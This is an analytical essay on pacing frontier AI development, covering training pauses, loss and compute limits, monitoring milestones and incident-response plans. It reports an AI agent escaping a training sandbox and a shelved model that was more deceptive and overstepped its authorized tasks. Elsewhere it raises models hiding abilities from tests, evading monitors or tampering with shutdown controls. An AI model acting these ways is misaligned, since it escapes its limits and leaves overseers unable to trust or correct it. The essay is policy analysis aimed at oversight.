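In September 2026, OpenAI twice held back its own work because of how its AI had behaved. It paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

| | Pause in training and testing | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI agent escaped a training sandbox | The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests |
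| What OpenAI did | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time | Dropped the October release |
| Cost | "A real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | A missed release; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The account of the pause comes from Constantin. Reuters reported the shelving on September 28 and included an explanation from OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

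Shelving a model protects the public by keeping it unreleased, but the company can still use it internally. Pausing training and testing also guards against accidents inside the company, which is where the agent got loose.

Anthropic's index can be used to estimate roughly how far a pause sets a developer back. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, a developer that stops for a month falls about 1.1 points behind a rival that keeps going, or about 2.3 points if progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic decided in November to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, which would set it back 1.6 to 3.1 points by the same method. The true loss is probably smaller, because researchers can plan and run small experiments while a large run waits. A company can absorb that loss once or twice, but it would find it hard to pause after every incident while its rivals kept going.

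Bad behavior triggered both decisions. A model that suddenly became much more capable but behaved well in tests would have triggered neither, so a developer also needs a plan that takes effect whenever ability jumps. OpenAI argues that such plans need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei called for slower development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates its three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has taken the first step on its own. On the third, Amodei welcomes White House moves toward a hotline with China for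 reporting AI incidents.

The new essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow frontier AI development as a whole.

Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June, Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support one if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks developers won't reach such an agreement, but calling a pause undesirable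 goes further than calling it impractical.

The speed limit is the most original of the five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a legal limit on AI building the next AI, and says a 14-day version is already in use at Anthropic. A minimum interval between rounds of improvement would prevent the runaway growth that Ord describes.

The time this limit gives people depends on the interval between rounds. Suppose the law required at least 14 days between rounds and each round made research 20 percent faster. After a year, there could have been 26 rounds, making research more than 100 times as fast. With three months between rounds, there could be only four, making research about twice as fast. A developer could also respond to a longer interval by putting more into each round, so the law would have to limit the size of the rounds as well as their number.

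Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices even before a law requires them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This could spread the use of embedded evaluators, which are a relatively small burden on a company. It is less likely to spread a slowdown, because a careful company that slows down gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't.

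Political support is uncertain too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Parekh points to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei all year on China and on open-source AI.

### OpenAI's limits and the loss yardstick

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay raised the question of how to measure the pace of AI. On November 22, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss in an article that Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence based on the same measure.

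Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Suppose developers set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, and one of them plans a training run that it expects, based on its scaling law, to end at 0.68. Before the run falls below 0.70, the developer has to show, for example, that its monitors catch 99 percent of the misbehavior that testers planted. If it can't, it stops the run at 0.70 and improves the monitors.

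The main advantage of this scheme is that it can work before anyone has built the dangerous model. A developer can forecast loss before training starts and check it throughout the run, while most ability tests need a model that is at least partly trained. Loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear, but a limit only has to make developers stop and examine the model at regular intervals.

A shared limit would need a shared test, though, because each company now measures loss on its own code. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's models on it. Without such a test, developers can compare only how fast their losses fall, so they would have to limit that rate instead. If the limit were 0.05 a year, OpenAI would need more than 14 months to go from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with under five months at its recent rate.

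### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan replied on December 4 that he wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures and thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes.

First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable without crossing it.

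Second, developers can change the measured loss without changing the model much, by setting up training or formatting the test differently. A company normally wants to report a low loss, but one close to a limit would want its loss to look high. It could leave some code that resembles the test out of pretraining, finish with a loss of 0.71 instead of 0.68, and teach the model that kind of code later.

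Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Pachocki himself worries that heavy rewards for reaching very hard goals can teach a model to reinterpret its principles to justify whatever works. If so, a loss limit could produce models that are just as capable but less well aligned.

The first and third objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that a solid science of alignment doesn't exist yet.

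Anyone using several measures must decide how to combine them. Suppose three measures each flag 10 percent of safe models and 60 percent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 10% | 60% |
| Any of the three | 27% | 94% |
| At least two of the three | 3% | 65% |

Requiring two flags catches more dangerous models than using one measure, and it interrupts fewer safe ones. Stopping after any single flag would catch far more dangerous models, but it would also interrupt more than a quarter of safe ones, and companies would soon lobby to drop the rule. The tests' errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that can hide its ability from one test may be able to hide it from all three.

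### Limiting computing power instead

Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses should count toward the limit. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety research and for serving outside users. Serving outside users spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

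Their definition of capabilities research has to work even when companies relabel what they do, so it includes some harmless work rather than risk missing real capabilities research. It leaves out activities that use very little computing power, because these hardly affect the total.

That last choice is reasonable for accounting, but it shows a weakness of any limit on computing power. A small experiment can lead to a method that makes all later training more efficient. If a law halved the computing power for capabilities research while better methods made each unit three times as productive, the effective amount would still rise by half. A METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to computing power for this reason, though he isn't sure that loss is the right measure either. Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger budgets, but it misses reinforcement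 learning, which a limit on computing power could cover, so the two would work better together than either would alone.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

Constantin notes that OpenAI's November 30 post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, and what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei has a better answer on who would check, since his law would include audits and embedded evaluators. It would also make penalties possible, but Congress would have to decide on them. Kaplan offers to share data and keep working with outside evaluators, which would help set a limit but isn't an agreement to stop at one.

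Some limits are much easier to check than others. An evaluator with access to a saved copy of a model could quickly measure its loss on secret text. AI's share of research is harder to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for companies to publish: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. It expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so regular updates would show whether an agreement had any effect.

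A penalty works only if the expected loss from breaking the limit is greater than the gain. If a company could gain $10 billion by crossing a limit and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. Many agreements rely instead on the threat that if one party breaks its promises, the others are released from theirs. This threat works poorly for AI because one breach, or even one false accusation, could restart the race at its most dangerous point.

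Accidents need separate treatment. A training run may end at 0.69 when the developer had forecast 0.71, and a heavy fine for that would encourage the developer to hide it. It would be better to require the developer to report the result at once and leave the model unused until it reaches the milestone for that level, and to fine concealment instead.

### The need for stronger models in defense

Slowing down can also leave people less protected. Attackers will eventually get models as good as today's best, and defenders want to find and fix weaknesses before then. OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly to improve defense against cyber threats, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

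Pachocki extends the argument to AI's own dangers. In *An Alien Mind*, he doubts that OpenAI will soon have a satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalizes unless more powerful AI helps develop it. If he is right, a developer that stops too early may lack the tools it needs to make the next model safe. But under his proposal, needing a stronger model would not entitle a developer to build one that it can't yet understand and monitor.

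How much a stronger model helps defenders depends on which part of their work is slowest. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have a similar model in six months. If software makers repair 100 flaws a month, 400 will still be open when the attackers arrive. Finding 2,000 flaws wouldn't help if repairs continued at the same speed, but doubling the repair speed would close all 1,000 original flaws in time. With Mythos Preview, repairs seem to have been the bottleneck, since software makers had fixed only about 1 percent of the flaws by the time of the announcement.

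The defense argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders access to existing models and to train models that write and test repairs. It is a weaker reason to rush the next general increase in ability. It would be a stronger one if a hostile developer were about to take the lead, since defenders could then face a model better than any of their own. A country's defenders can accept a slowdown as long as their lead, minus the time they need for repairs. With a nine-month lead and six months of repairs, for instance, they could accept a slowdown of about three months.

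### Planning for an emergency

Limits and thresholds are meant to prevent emergencies, but developers also need a plan in case these measures fail. China's government divides emergency management into four phases and is extending the system to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, compares these phases with the safety policies of frontier AI developers. It finds that the policies closely match the first two phases, prevention and warning.

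| Phase | What it could involve for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards before release |
| Warning | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and alerts to the authorities |
| Response | Shutting down agents, closing off access, helping the people affected |
| Recovery | Repairing the damage, finding the cause, deciding when to restart |

The match could make such policies easier to adopt in China, because officials wouldn't need a new theory of regulation. It might also help rival governments coordinate, since a Chinese official and an American company could at least agree on which phase an incident had reached. Companies give the later phases much less attention in their policies.

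In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha explains that companies invest too little in preparing for a coordinated response because they pay the full cost while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a response plan costs $20 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which $10 million would have fallen on the developer. The plan's benefit to society is five times its cost, but the developer loses $10 million by paying for it. Mengesha draws solutions from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, such as commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent bodies where the parties can coordinate.

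The argument is convincing for harm to outsiders. It applies less to accidents that would badly damage the developer, and OpenAI paused even though no law required it to. But a company's plan for its own accidents won't necessarily cover what a hospital or a rival developer should do.

### What a response plan contains

A plan should settle in advance who is told, who can halt the system, and how defenders get early access. The deadlines below are only an example.

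| Time after discovery | Action |
|---|---|
| One hour | The person on duty halts the affected agents and saves a complete record |
| One day | The company tells its board, its embedded evaluators and anyone whose systems the agents reached |
| Three days | The company tells the government and other developers with similar models |
| One week | Selected defenders get access to the model or to its findings |
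| Before restarting | Someone outside the project confirms that the company has found and fixed the cause |

The people whose systems were affected should be among the first to be told. The Australian government could have spent the three months before it learned of the Medicare breach looking for copied data. Other developers also need to know, because their models may have gained the same ability at about the same time or may fail in the same way.

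Stopping AI agents should be easier than restarting them. Suppose stopping a group of agents for a day costs $20 million and a serious incident would cost $2 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such an incident is above 1 percent, even though 99 in 100 stops at that threshold will be unnecessary. An engineer who needs an executive's approval, or expects to be blamed for a false alarm, will wait for much stronger evidence. The plan should therefore let one person on each shift stop the work alone, and require several people to agree before it resumes.

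That person also needs a switch that reliably stops every agent involved. In the Hugging Face attack, stopping only the agent that first looked suspicious would have left hundreds of others running. The agents must not be able to tamper with the controls, and the company has to test them on a busy day. If a model suddenly gains an ability but hasn't misbehaved, the same person might stop further training and limit internal access until testers have looked for other new abilities.

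Giving more defenders early access can protect more systems, but it also raises the risk of a leak. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. If each organization had a 1 percent chance of leaking access to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. But a small group leaves out most hospitals, water companies and local governments. A developer could keep the model within the small group and send everyone else the repairs. It could also run security checks on companies that want access before they need it, since choosing and approving them during an emergency would use up much of the head start.

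### Preparing before anyone knows which way a surprise will go

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, makes a general case for early work. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that some problems will arrive before we have superintelligent advisers to help with them, and that others will become much harder to solve once someone has gained a decisive advantage. Their main concern of the second kind is extreme concentration of power. For some other problems, they accept the usual reason to wait, which is that we will soon have superintelligent advisers who could solve most problems better than we can now.

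Institutions would have very little time to react at that speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. If it had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted about 31 hours. Leaders could use AI to analyze their options faster, but they would still need to sleep, consult allies and persuade their own officials. So rules about who decides, and on what evidence, are among the most useful things to settle early.

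Resilience is another kind of preparation that doesn't depend on a good forecast. A hospital with offline copies of its records, and staff who have practiced working without computers, can survive an attack by a person, an AI, or a person misusing an AI. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would help against both natural and engineered epidemics. Resilience reduces the damage from incidents that societies can recover from, but it offers much less protection against AI that could also take control of the recovery.

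Good surprises also need preparation. An Axios article on the Anthropic Institute quotes the question of how to "massively broaden the size of those pipes" before the abundance arrives. The institute is partly a research group and partly an early-warning system, and it studies, among other things, how AI's economic gains spread and who captures them. Anthropic has promised to use it to publish more about how much AI is speeding up the company's own work.

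October's mathematics release shows how quickly a backlog can form. If specialists could check 50 manuscripts a month, 722 would take them more than 14 months. If 42 percent of the manuscripts needed no further checking, the same as the share of results that came with complete Lean proofs, the wait would fall to a little over eight months. Mathematicians could shorten it further by asking developers to submit computer-checkable proofs and by deciding which results to study first. Specialists would still have to explain what the results mean, which software can't yet do in cases like the Riemann proof.

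Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and AI begins to supply 1,000 good candidates a year. After the first year, 900 would be waiting. Doubling trials would still leave 800, so choosing which drugs to test becomes as important as testing more of them. Regulators could prepare by agreeing on how to rank candidates, training more reviewers and keeping a network of hospitals ready to enroll patients. If the candidates never came, that network could still test ordinary drugs faster, and test vaccines in an epidemic.

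People who can check results are useful for unwelcome surprises too. HAWK's designers were able to withdraw it a day after Anthropic announced the attack because people with the right skills could confirm that the attack worked. Physics departments could maintain similar skills by paying beginners to check results by hand now, including many that AI gets right.
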